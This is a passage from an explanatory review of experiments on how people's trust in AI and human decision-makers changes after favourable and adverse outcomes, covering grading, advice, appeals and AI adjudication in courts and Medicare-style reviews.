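Esch and colleagues tested the same questions in a real setting and measured trust directly. They ran the study in 39 courses at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt over four semesters, starting in the summer term of 2023. They randomly assigned 20 courses to the AI and 19 to the lecturers, who paused for two or three minutes before announcing the result so that students would believe the lecturers had chosen the topics themselves. Some lecturers in each group also said that the process was fair.

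The analysis included 329 of the 614 students who took part. The researchers excluded 186 students who had already encountered the experiment in another course, and excluded most of the others for not finishing the survey. Students themselves rated how favourable their topic was, from 1 to 5.

Esch and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not, so a value below 1 is evidence against the effect. They treated values above 3 or below 0.33 as conclusive.

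| Effect on trust | Bayes factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability of the topic | About 9 × 10¹⁸ | Overwhelming evidence for an effect |
| AI or lecturer | 0.27 | Data about 4 times as probable without an effect |
| Lecturer's statement that the process was fair | 0.19 | Data about 5 times as probable without an effect |
| Favourability × decider | 0.12 | Data about 8 times as probable without an interaction |

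Students with better topics trusted the decision-maker more, and the difference seemed to be the same size for an AI and a lecturer. The Bayes factor was even larger for satisfaction, at about 2 × 10³⁹. Since the same students answered both questions, the outcome was probably more closely tied to satisfaction than to trust.

The evidence against an effect of the decider is much weaker than the evidence for an effect of favourability. The researchers had planned to stop collecting data once the Bayes factors for the decider were conclusive either way, and 0.27 only just meets that threshold. In courses where the lecturer said nothing about fairness, trust averaged 4.13 for lecturers and 3.72 for the AI. Where the lecturer called the process fair, the averages were 4.02 and 3.98. The Bayes factor of 0.49 for this interaction is inconclusive, so the statement may have closed a real gap, or the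 gap may have been due to chance.

The more interesting result is that favourability and decider did not interact. The gap between satisfied and dissatisfied students was no smaller when an AI chose the topics, at least for a simple task in which students had already listed their preferences. A smaller gap would be expected if AI gets less credit for good news or less blame for bad news. Perhaps students take little pride in getting their first choice of presentation topic and don't suspect a lecturer of selfishness for assigning their fourth.

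These results don't show whether unfavourable outcomes lowered trust more than favourable ones raised it. The analysis fitted a single straight line to the whole favourability scale, which assumes that a step down lowers trust by exactly as much as a step up raises it. Suppose equal numbers of students rated their topic 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their average trust was 2.2, 3.2, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6. Compared with students who gave the middle rating, trust was 2 points lower among those with the worst topics and only 0.4 points higher among those with the best. The best-fitting straight line through these averages rises by 0.6 per step, so it would put both differences at 1.2 points.

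Esch and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could fit separate lines above and below the middle of the scale. That would help, but the midpoint isn't necessarily a neutral result. A student who expected their first choice might give their second choice a 3 and still feel let down. Students also rated favourability after the allocation, so those who trusted the lecturer may have rated their topic higher. Trust would then partly determine the favourability ratings, and random assignment of courses can't fix this because it didn't determine which topic each student got.

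The study also provides little evidence about serious refusals. The algorithm worked from the students' own preferences, and the worst outcome was a dull topic for one term. Esch and colleagues suggest that later experiments should deliberately assign very unfavourable outcomes, because whether a human or an algorithm decides may matter more when the loss is serious.

### An experiment with a neutral result

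Lopez and Garza, in *Consumer bias against evaluations received by artificial intelligence*, come closer to testing asymmetry because their first experiment included a neutral result. They recruited 152 people from MTurk, who spent three minutes writing an essay about a typical day in their life. Each participant then received a score from either a cartoon robot called e-77, which introduced itself as an AI, or a cartoon psychologist called Mark. The score was randomly assigned as excellent (100), neutral (80) or poor (50). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair and reliable the evaluation was, and how truly it reflected their performance.

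| Evaluator | Poor score | Neutral score | Excellent score | Rise from neutral | Fall from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.21 | 5.58 | 5.31 | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| AI | 2.62 | 4.81 | 5.26 | 0.45 | 2.19 |

Lopez and Garza concluded that people are biased against AI when its evaluation is negative. The results for poor and excellent scores fit that conclusion, because people rated the AI much lower than the human after a poor score and about the same after an excellent one. But they also rated the AI lower after a neutral score. Compared with these neutral-score ratings, the AI's ratings fell further than the human's after a poor score and rose further after an excellent one. Neither difference is statistically clear with about 25 people in each group, but they suggest that an AI's scores may move opinion more than a human's in both directions.

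For the AI, the fall exceeded the rise by 1.74 points. For the human, it exceeded it by 1.64, because an excellent score did not raise ratings at all. Judging from the spread of the answers, the margins of error are roughly 1.1 and 0.9 points. So the experiment found an asymmetry for both evaluators, but no sign that it was larger for the AI. (Lopez and Garza report some results as more certain than their own test statistics imply. The probability of seeing an interaction this large by chance should be about 0.005, for example, and not below 0.001. The main pattern survives the correction.)

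Research on grading also suggests that AI starts from a lower baseline of trust. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* describes a study of undergraduates who could not reliably tell whether a human or an AI had marked their essays. Their confidence in the marks fell once they learned that the marker was an AI, apparently because of the AI label alone.

In Lopez and Garza's experiment, an excellent score was 20 points above the neutral score and a poor score was 30 points below it. The AI's fairness ratings fell by 0.073 for each point below neutral and rose by 0.023 for each point above it. Adjusting for the unequal distances reduces the ratio of fall to rise from 4.9 to about 3.2.

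The fairness questions also limit how high ratings could go, because they are about whether the score reflects the writer's performance. People who write an essay in three minutes may doubt that it deserves 100, so an evaluator who gives full marks can seem generous but inaccurate. This may be why participants rated the human evaluator slightly higher after a score of 80 than after a perfect score. A question about trust, or about willingness to let the same evaluator mark an important exam, might have produced a different pattern.

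Two further experiments left out the neutral score but repeated the comparison of good and bad news. The average fairness ratings were:

| Experiment | Human, excellent | AI, excellent | Human, poor | AI, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 MTurk workers | 5.75 | 5.72 | 4.07 | 2.71 |
| 136 students | 5.87 | 5.78 | 3.82 | 2.51 |

The second of these experiments removed the cartoons, which could have affected the earlier results because a psychologist may seem more expert than a toy-like robot. Students instead waited 24 hours for an email from either "the research assistant" or "the AI algorithm". The difference between human and AI after a poor score hardly changed, so the cartoons probably did not cause it.

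Lopez and Garza attribute this difference to anxiety about not knowing how the AI reached its verdict. Students with a poor score from the AI worried more that nobody could work out how the evaluator made decisions, and students who worried more thought the evaluation was less fair. After an excellent score, whether the evaluator was an AI or a human made little difference to this worry, perhaps because most people who get full marks have no reason to ask how they were marked.

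If anxiety is the mechanism, it should make ratings fall further after an adverse AI decision without changing how much they rise after a favourable one, assuming equal baselines. But the neutral scores suggest that the baselines were not equal, and they came from an experiment that didn't measure anxiety. Students also reported their anxiety and rated fairness at the same point, after seeing their marks. A student annoyed by a low mark might express that annoyance in both answers, so the anxiety may not have caused the lower fairness rating.

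Testing the explanation would take an experiment that gives some people reasons for their score, since neither e-77 nor Mark gave any. If opacity causes the extra fall, reasons should help people with poor scores much more than people with excellent ones. According to *Rejected by an AI?*, earlier studies found that applicants react better to a human recruiter's rejection letter when it gives reasons, especially if it says why the successful candidate was better qualified. Demirdag likewise found that people trusted an algorithm's decision more when they could see what information it had used.

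This account implies that people react worse to bad news from an AI than from a human, while Yalcin and colleagues' account implies that they react about the same, and Garvey and colleagues' that they react better. The experiments differ in what people were likely to wonder about. A customer facing a high fare wonders whether someone is exploiting them, and a machine seems less likely to do that. A writer with a low mark wonders whether the marker understood the essay, and may doubt a machine more. A refused patient could wonder about either.

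How much of the asymmetry in the essay experiment was bias depends on what scores people expected, and Lopez and Garza did not ask them. If fairness ratings behaved like an unbiased estimate of the AI's reliability, and a score of 80 left that estimate unchanged, then people who thought an excellent score was about five times as likely as a poor one could reasonably lower their ratings 4.9 times as much after a poor score as they raised them after an excellent one. Many people writing about their own day for a small payment may have had such expectations. But the average ratings of the human evaluator could not fit this explanation exactly, whatever people expected, because both the excellent and the poor score left ratings below the neutral level.

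## How trust moves over repeated AI successes and errors

In studies of AI advice, participants use the same AI dozens of times and can rate their trust after every answer. Researchers can therefore measure both rises and falls in each person's trust, using the previous rating as the baseline, which most experiments on winning and losing do not allow.

However, these participants are operators, and they usually find out whether the AI was right. A patient whose request is refused learns only the outcome, which is much weaker evidence against an AI than a known error. The research on AI advice therefore applies best to patients who are certain that the rules support their request, or who later prove it on appeal.

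### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over a more accurate algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced part of this preference to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the role of a business school's admissions officer and predicted how past students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

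Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some made 15 predictions and saw how their own had turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus. Among those who saw both, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat them. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, followed a similar pattern:

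| Results seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own only | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's only | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Compared with people who saw no results, those who saw only the model's results had 0.55 points less confidence in the model, and those who saw only their own results had 0.23 points less confidence in themselves. The second difference could be due to chance.

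But each set of 15 results mixed good and bad predictions, so the ratings show a net change, not the effect of a single error. The model was also fairly inaccurate. Each of ten predictions earned $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth, and the model would have earned $1.78 on average, so only about 18% of its predictions came that close. Anyone who had expected half of them to do so had good reason to lose confidence in the model. But choosing their own predictions instead was a mistake, because those would have earned $1.38.

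In the fourth study, participants chose between the model and another person. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it by 0.44 points, and seeing the other person's results lowered confidence in that person by 0.32 points. These two drops are much closer than those in the first study, where the larger gap may partly reflect people's reluctance to think less of themselves.

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, found that people considered an algorithm's error less acceptable than a human's and felt more negative about it, but blamed the algorithm less and held it less accountable. They analysed the reactions of 709 people who read about a man whom either a human or an algorithm had wrongly rejected for a job or a mortgage. The pattern was the same for jobs and mortgages, and for mild and severe consequences. These readers were onlookers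 who knew for certain that the rejection was wrong, which the man himself might not have known.

### Trust after every answer

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured the effect of single successes and errors on trust. Its 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials that tested which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they made a first choice, received a suggestion from an algorithm, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the algorithm on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to 0–100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group.

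| First choice | Final choice | Change in trust after correct advice | Change in trust after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 | −4.2 |
| Right | Right | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | +1.9 | Too rare to analyse |
| Right | Wrong | Too rare to analyse | −5.0 |

Within each of the first two rows, only the quality of the advice differs. Trust fell 2.6 times as far as it rose in one row and 3.1 times as far in the other. This is a clear trust asymmetry, but not clear evidence of negativity bias. On the no-bias benchmark, someone who expects an algorithm to be right 75% of the time should lose three times as much trust after an error as they gain after a success. Participants who had noticed how often their algorithm was right could reasonably have expected more than 75% accuracy in the 80% and 90% groups, and only slightly less in the 70% group.

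This explanation fits less well with the finding that the algorithm's reliability had no clear effect on the size of the rises and falls in trust, since the benchmark ratio is 2.3 for an algorithm that is right 70% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. With 75 people split between three groups, the study could have missed a difference. Participants also knew only that the algorithm was imperfect, so they had to work out its reliability as they went along.

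Older studies of automation used much rarer errors. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump failed twice in 50 trials. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed. But the benchmark ratio for a pump that works 96% of the time is 24, so a sharp drop after a rare fault is weak evidence of bias.

In the picture test, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when participants abandoned a correct answer to follow it, and by 3.7 points when they ignored it. The larger drop is probably the better guide to how decision subjects react, because a patient can't ignore a wrong refusal the way an operator can often ignore bad advice.

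People may lose more trust after an AI error if they had already reached the right answer themselves. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, an AI checked whether pharmacists had accepted the right medication. When it rejected a correct one, trust fell most among pharmacists who had decided before the AI intervened. A patient who has checked that their request meets the coverage rules is in a similar position.

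Pharmacists may forgive a wrong rejection because it errs on the side of caution. One participant in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* reported losing less trust after such rejections, and saw the AI as a "cautionary tool". A wrong rejection makes the pharmacist check the bottle again, but it leaves a patient without treatment.

### When correct answers count for more than errors

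Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found a case in which people gave more weight to an AI's correct answers than to its errors, which suggests that negativity bias is not a fixed feature of how people learn about AI. They recruited 200 people online, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then named the most common colour and stated its confidence, from 0% to 100%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether their judgement was right.

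The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed. In one group the AI was overconfident, and was more likely right than wrong only when it stated more than about 75% confidence. In another it was underconfident, and the threshold was about 25%. A third group had an AI whose confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy, and a fourth had one that was more often right when it was less confident.

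Li and Steyvers modelled each participant's belief with a formula based on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence.

Here b is baseline trust, the tendency to believe the AI whatever confidence it states, and w is how strongly the participant responds to that confidence. After each trial, the model takes the result (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and subtracts the probability the participant had given to the AI being right. Baseline trust changes by this difference multiplied by a learning rate, which can differ between correct answers and errors.

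At the start, b averaged 0.60, so a typical participant thought an AI that stated 50% confidence was about 65% likely to be right. An error differs from that expectation by 0.65 and a correct answer by 0.35. Even with equal learning rates, baseline trust would fall 1.8 times as far after an error as it would rise after a correct answer, in line with the no-bias benchmark. The difference between the learning rates shows how far people depart from that ratio. The last two columns use the estimated rates to calculate the change in how likely this typical participant thinks the AI is to be right when it states 50% confidence.

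| AI | Learning rate after an error | Learning rate after a correct answer | Fall after an error | Rise after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.46 | 0.29 | 7.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Underconfident | 0.14 | 0.51 | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, errors got about 1.6 times as much weight as correct answers. With the underconfident AI, correct answers got about 3.6 times as much weight as errors, enough for trust to rise further than it fell even though errors were more surprising. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned people to the groups, so a fixed negativity bias should have given errors more weight in both. They think people learn most from whichever result best reveals the AI's flaw, such as a confident mistake by an overconfident AI or a hesitant success by an underconfident one. Errors and correct answers got more equal weight in the other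 two groups.

Even with the overconfident AI, participants learned how much to attend to the AI's confidence more from its correct answers than from its errors. The learning rate for this parameter, w, was 0.55 after correct answers and 0.05 after errors.

The learning rates may partly reflect the direction in which participants had to adjust their trust. To do well, they had to lower their baseline trust in the overconfident AI and raise it in the underconfident one. A model with separate learning rates for errors and correct answers can represent the decrease as extra weight on errors and the increase as extra weight on correct answers.

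The AI's errors also didn't reduce participants' pay, because they earned one cent for each correct judgment, including when they correctly predicted that the AI was wrong. The reversal is good evidence against a fixed bias towards errors, but people could still give extra weight to results that hurt them, such as a refusal.

### When an AI corrects a human adviser

An AI can also reveal someone else's error. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning a semester's courses with a human adviser in a simulated chat. For some, one chosen course broke the rules and the adviser missed this at first. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the choice, or received an automatic warning from an AI monitoring the chat. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

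These participants resemble decision subjects more than operators do, because they relied on a process they couldn't check. Afterwards they rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. Without an AI, the average was 84.6 when the adviser made no mistake and 63.9 when the adviser did. When the adviser could use an AI, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. Students who saw the AI catch a mistake trusted it no more clearly or strongly than those who saw nothing go wrong.

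The "asymmetric" in the title means that the human lost trust while the AI gained none. Nobody rated the adviser before the chat, so the experiment can't show whether the adviser's mistakes lowered trust more than smooth sessions raised it.

Perhaps the AI gained no trust because participants already expected a checking tool to catch mistakes. The AI was always right when it intervened, so the experiment can't show how trust in it would change after it made an error. Kim and colleagues suggest that students held the adviser responsible because that was the person they dealt with, although the researchers did not ask them about responsibility directly.

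An adviser's mistake may have put students off less when an AI caught it. On a 1-to-7 scale of how likely they were to use the adviser again, students' ratings were 2.0 points lower after a mistake when no AI was involved, 1.2 lower when the adviser called on an AI and 0.6 lower when an AI monitored the chat automatically. However, the differences between these three drops were not statistically clear.

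### Whether trust recovers

If an error lowers trust about three times as much as a success raises it, three successes should roughly restore the lost trust. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants rated an automated vehicle at each intersection. Their trust dropped sharply when they noticed that the vehicle was imperfect, then gradually recovered over the following intersections if it made no more errors. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, trust in a wearable gripping device returned to its original level once the errors stopped.

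An apology may also help restore trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust in a construction robot that delivered materials. Trust averaged 65.3 before people worked with the robot, 76.5 after it succeeded, 57.0 after it failed and 65.6 after it apologised with a sad face. Trust fell more after the failure (19.5 points) than it had risen after the success (11.2 points), but the failure left it only 8.3 points below the original baseline. In a second task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and recovered only to 61.0.

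Explanations seem to speed up the recovery of trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study with 38 participants, trust partly recovered even when the robot gave no explanation for what it had done. By the end, trust averaged 7.89 with an explanation, close to its level before the incident, and 6.21 without one.

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of financial advice. A single error lowered trust substantially, and an explanation afterwards helped restore it, sometimes above its original level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation. Full recovery is not necessarily a good result, because an explanation can restore trust without making the next piece of advice more accurate.

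In some studies, trust does not fall and then recover. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after a failure, which surprised the researchers. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that trust declined over 21 cases in one series but stayed fairly steady in another, so which cases people see may matter as much as the number of errors.

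The timing of an error can also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed most of their 364 participants one false alarm among 14 images. Final trust depended on when the false alarm came and how serious it was, not just on the AI's accuracy. In *When Algorithms Err* (2023), timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions, but decision subjects don't have that control.

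Most of these recoveries depended on further experience with the same system, which a patient with a single request doesn't get. An explanation doesn't require a second case, but in Han and Ko's experiment the explanation followed a visible error. When a company rightly refuses a patient's request, there is no error to explain, so the explanation has to convince the patient that their claim was weaker than they thought.

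## Whether an AI adjudicator can keep the trust of those it rules against

Most litigants, like most patients, have only one case, so a court can't win back the losers by deciding their later cases well. Yet courts have ruled against people for centuries and kept enough public support to carry on. A simple argument concludes that an AI adjudicator would find this harder:

1. Courts keep public support after unpopular rulings because they have diffuse support, loyalty that doesn't depend on liking the latest decisions.
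2. That loyalty comes from long experience of courts, their symbols, the office of judge, the right to appeal and reasons given in public.
3. An AI adjudicator lacks some of these.
4. An adverse ruling will therefore cost an AI adjudicator more trust than the same ruling would cost a court.

### What protects a court

Diffuse support protects courts only up to a point. The US Supreme Court kept its support through decades of disputed rulings but lost much of it after *Dobbs*. Some courts also have little support to begin with. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people may trust algorithmic judges more in places where the courts are poorly regarded.

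Diffuse support for an institution also differs from the trust of someone it has just ruled against. A voter in Oregon may want Medicare to keep reviewing requests, while a patient in Ohio whose request was refused distrusts the company that reviewed it. An AI adjudicator could therefore have little diffuse support and still keep the trust of most people it refuses, or the reverse.

The claim that AI lacks what courts have is true of some items on the list and not of others:

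| What may protect a court | Whether an AI adjudicator could have it |
|---|---|
| Long experience | Not at first, although auditors could check thousands of its decisions within months |
| Symbols, such as robes and a courtroom | Only if a court lends them |
| A judge who answers for the ruling | Only if a person signs the decision and takes responsibility for it |
| Appeal | Yes, if someone independent of the software hears it |
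| Reasons | Yes, but the stated reasons may not be how the software reached its result |

The argument depends on which sources of loyalty to courts matter most. In Gibson's surveys, support for the Supreme Court was strongly linked to belief in the rule of law. If loyalty to courts is mainly loyalty to the rule of law, some of it might extend to software that applies published rules. If it comes mainly from long experience with courts, a new AI adjudicator would lack it.

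The argument also leaves out that dividing cases among many judges may do a lot to protect trust in the courts. A litigant who suspects a mistake can blame the judge and still mostly trust the courts. If one program decides every case, the litigant has no individual judge to blame, so a suspected mistake reduces their trust in the whole system.

Published audits could make it an advantage to have a single program decide many cases. A thousand audited decisions by one program are a better guide to its next decision than a thousand by a hundred judges are to the next decision one of those judges makes, provided the program hasn't changed.

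### The gap between human and AI judges

The human–AI fairness gap is how much less fair people rate a decision when they think an AI made it rather than a human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, measured it with stories about a man who always loses. In one, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera; in another, a court keeps him in jail until his trial; in a third, a court gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

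In the first experiment, 1,710 American adults each read one story in which either a human or an algorithm made the decision. The stories described both as highly accurate. In some versions John got a hearing. If the algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The stories also varied in whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that John or anyone else could follow it through a flowchart and see how much each factor counted. A second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The table shows how much each feature changed the rating of procedural fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7.

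| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Interpretable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an interpretable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. It could matter in practice, because many human officials decide from the file alone and never explain themselves clearly. But people still rated a human judge who offered both as fairer than the algorithm, since both features improved the ratings of human judges at least as much as those of the algorithm.

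The readers were onlookers, and John lost in every version, so the experiments can't show whether losing widened the gap. That would require ratings from before the ruling. The closest evidence comes from two experiments by Yalcin and colleagues, who asked 1,822 American MTurk workers to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, and that either an experienced judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. Participants gave their ratings before any ruling, so the experiments didn't vary the outcome.

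The trust score combined ratings of how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge seemed, on a scale from 1 to 9. The human judge averaged 6.64 in the first experiment and 6.58 in the second, while the algorithm averaged 5.71 and 5.65, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap was smaller in the John Smith experiments, at about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first and a third in the second, judging from the spread of answers.

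So the gap was larger before any ruling than after an adverse one. The comparison is loose, because the questions, cases and participants all differed, but it doesn't support the idea that losing damages trust in an AI more than trust in a human. Lopez and Garza's essay experiment, which did include a neutral result, also found no clear difference between how much trust fell for an AI and for a human.

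Lower initial trust in an AI still affects who chooses to use it. In the first experiment, participants' willingness to submit their divorce to the court averaged about 8.4 with a human judge and 5.6 with an algorithm, on a scale from 1 to 11, although they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. Unlike Medicare patients in the pilot states, users of the AAA's arbitration service choose it, so people who distrust AI will tend to stay away. A survey of the service's users would therefore overstate how much the general public would trust it.

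Emotional complications in a case, such as a spouse's mental health problems, lowered trust in the algorithm, but technical ones, such as a mortgage and unequal shares of property, did not. In the second experiment, both kinds lowered trust in the human judge. Checking a medical record against coverage rules is closer to the technical kind, so people may object less to an AI doing that than to one deciding family court cases.

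Chen and colleagues also looked at what might explain the gap in the bail story. They estimated how much of it came from doubts about four things:

- whether the decider was accurate (29%);
- whether it considered all the facts (27%);
- whether it understood John's perspective (12%);
- whether John felt he had a chance to make his case (2%).

If that is right, an AI judge's main problem is that people doubt the quality of its work, even after reading that it is highly accurate, rather than that it lacks a human touch. A good public record might change their minds. But the percentages depend on strong assumptions. Readers gave all these ratings at about the same time, and someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge may rate it as less accurate for that reason.

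### Borrowing a court's standing

Yalcin and colleagues cite an argument by Colin Rule and Larry Friedberg that trust in an online dispute system comes partly from the setting in which it operates. If a respected court installs an AI adjudicator, people may extend their trust in the court to the software.

The first John Smith experiment offers a hint of this. These are the average fairness ratings for each story:

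| Story | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund, decided in private arbitration | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail, decided in court | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentencing, decided in court | 4.97 | 4.42 |

People rated an algorithm in a criminal court as fairer than a human in private arbitration. Chen and colleagues think people may see public courts as generally fairer than arbitration. But participants may also have sympathised more with the customer in the arbitration case, whose new camera had a smudged lens, than with the bank robber in the criminal case. A better test would keep the camera dispute the same and vary only whether a court or a private company runs the algorithm. If the setting does matter, the AAA's service would gain less trust from it than a court's own system would.

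But a court that lends its standing to software also puts that standing at risk. Human judges' errors are scattered, while software can repeat one error everywhere. If 100 judges each decide 100 cases a year, and one of them misreads a rule that affects a tenth of cases, 10 decisions will be wrong. If the court's software misreads the same rule in all 10,000 cases, 1,000 will be wrong, and news reports will name the court. People may also blame the institution they dealt with rather than its tool. In the experiment on course planning, people trusted the human adviser less after a mistake, even when an AI caught it.

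*Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) describes two controversial algorithms, one that judges used and one that a court ruled against. American judges use COMPAS software to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and reports that it produced racially discriminatory results caused public outrage. Civil rights organisations challenged SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, in the District Court of The Hague, which ruled that it violated the right to privacy. The Dutch court could act as an outside check on SyRI, whereas public anger over COMPAS extended to the judges who relied on it. Neither case has before-and-after measures of trust in the courts, so the size of any damage is unknown.

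### Why procedure matters most to people who lose

A fair procedure makes people more willing to accept a decision, which psychologists call the fair process effect. In 1996 Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples and found that the effect was stronger when the outcome was bad. Losers look for reasons to reject a decision, such as a careless procedure, while winners seldom ask how it was made. The Dutch motoring cases followed this pattern.

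If this holds for AI, procedure could determine whether trust falls more after an adverse decision than it rises after a favourable one. Suppose trust starts at 60 and a careless procedure leaves winners at 66 and losers at 48, so the fall is twice the rise. A better procedure that adds 2 points for winners and 8 for losers would leave them at 68 and 56, making the fall half the rise. By the fixed-step formula, trust would then erode only if more than 67% of decisions were adverse, up from 33% under the careless procedure.

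The stories about John Smith can't be used to test this because he never won. René Kizilcec came closer to testing it in a 2016 field experiment with 103 students on an online course. Other students marked their work, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for bias. Some students got only the grade, others also got a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third group got the grade, the explanation, the original marks and the calculations.

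Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had the short explanation. Giving them more detail eroded that benefit. Among students whose grade met their expectations, the explanation made no difference to trust. The students were responding to real grades on their own work, and the pattern matches the fair process effect. However, Kizilcec randomised the explanation but not the grade, and with only 103 students in the study, each group of disappointed students must have been small.

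The explanation may have persuaded students that the algorithm was careful, or that their own work was weaker than they had thought. A patient who reads why their request fails the coverage rules could draw either conclusion, but only the first is about the system. Simply assuring people that a process is fair seems to do less, since the German lecturers' assurances had no detectable effect on students' trust.

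Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested which kinds of reasons help. They showed 4,250 German adults letters about three official decisions: an asylum seeker's move to another city, a daycare place and a place on a master's course. Each letter either was signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated. The decisions were about other people, not the participants, and the researchers did not vary the outcomes, so the daycare letter was always a refusal.

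The table gives the effect of each kind of reason on fairness ratings from 1 to 7, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria and why this applicant got this result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

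Reasons about the individual case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. The lead of human decisions over automated ones shrank from about 0.6 points without reasons to about 0.2 with them. It almost disappeared for the university place. For the daycare refusal it fell from 0.63 to between 0.26 and 0.36, so whether the decision was labelled human or automated still mattered somewhat in the case where the applicant clearly lost.

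In the daycare case, people rated the letter less fair when it said the mother might have got a place by considering centres further away than when it said her chosen centres were full. Both explanations could be true. Perhaps telling someone how they could have got a better outcome sounds like blaming them, although the same difference did not appear in the other two cases.

Mentioning the "applicable regulations" gives the applicant no information, yet it raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Participants' ratings of the result and of the applicant's treatment were closely correlated (0.88), so giving reasons may have raised ratings mainly by making the result look correct. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator could exploit such effects by offering long hearings that never change the result, or soothing but untrue explanations.

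### Appeals

An appeal is harder to fake because it sometimes changes the result. It can also give people who lose twice a good reason to trust the outcome. For example, the software that decided 1,000 requests refused 320, 35 of them wrongly. If every refused patient appealed to a clinician who judged independently and was right 95% of the time, the clinician would correct about 33 of the 35 mistakes and wrongly reverse about 14 sound refusals. Fewer than 1% of the patients still refused would have been refused wrongly, compared with 11% before the appeal.

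That benefit depends on the clinician judging the case independently. If the clinician sees the software's conclusion first and repeats half of its mistakes, about 6% of the remaining refusals would be wrong. Many patients also won't appeal, so the first decision still has to be good.

People seem to value the chance to contest a decision. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues ran an experiment with 267 people about an algorithm that decided loan applications. They varied the stakes and three safeguards (explanations, human oversight and the right to contest the decision), but not the outcome. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness.

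Giving reasons and allowing appeals may help a court keep the trust of people it rules against, and an AI adjudicator can do both. But the loan experiment measured fairness at only one point in time, so it can't show whether people who lose an appeal trust the system more than people who never had one. Losing a second time could also make them angrier.

### When a human has the final say

In a hybrid procedure, a human consults an AI recommendation and makes the final decision. The AAA's arbitrators and the clinicians who sign Medicare refusals work in roughly this way. Unlike software alone, a hybrid procedure has a person who answers for the ruling.

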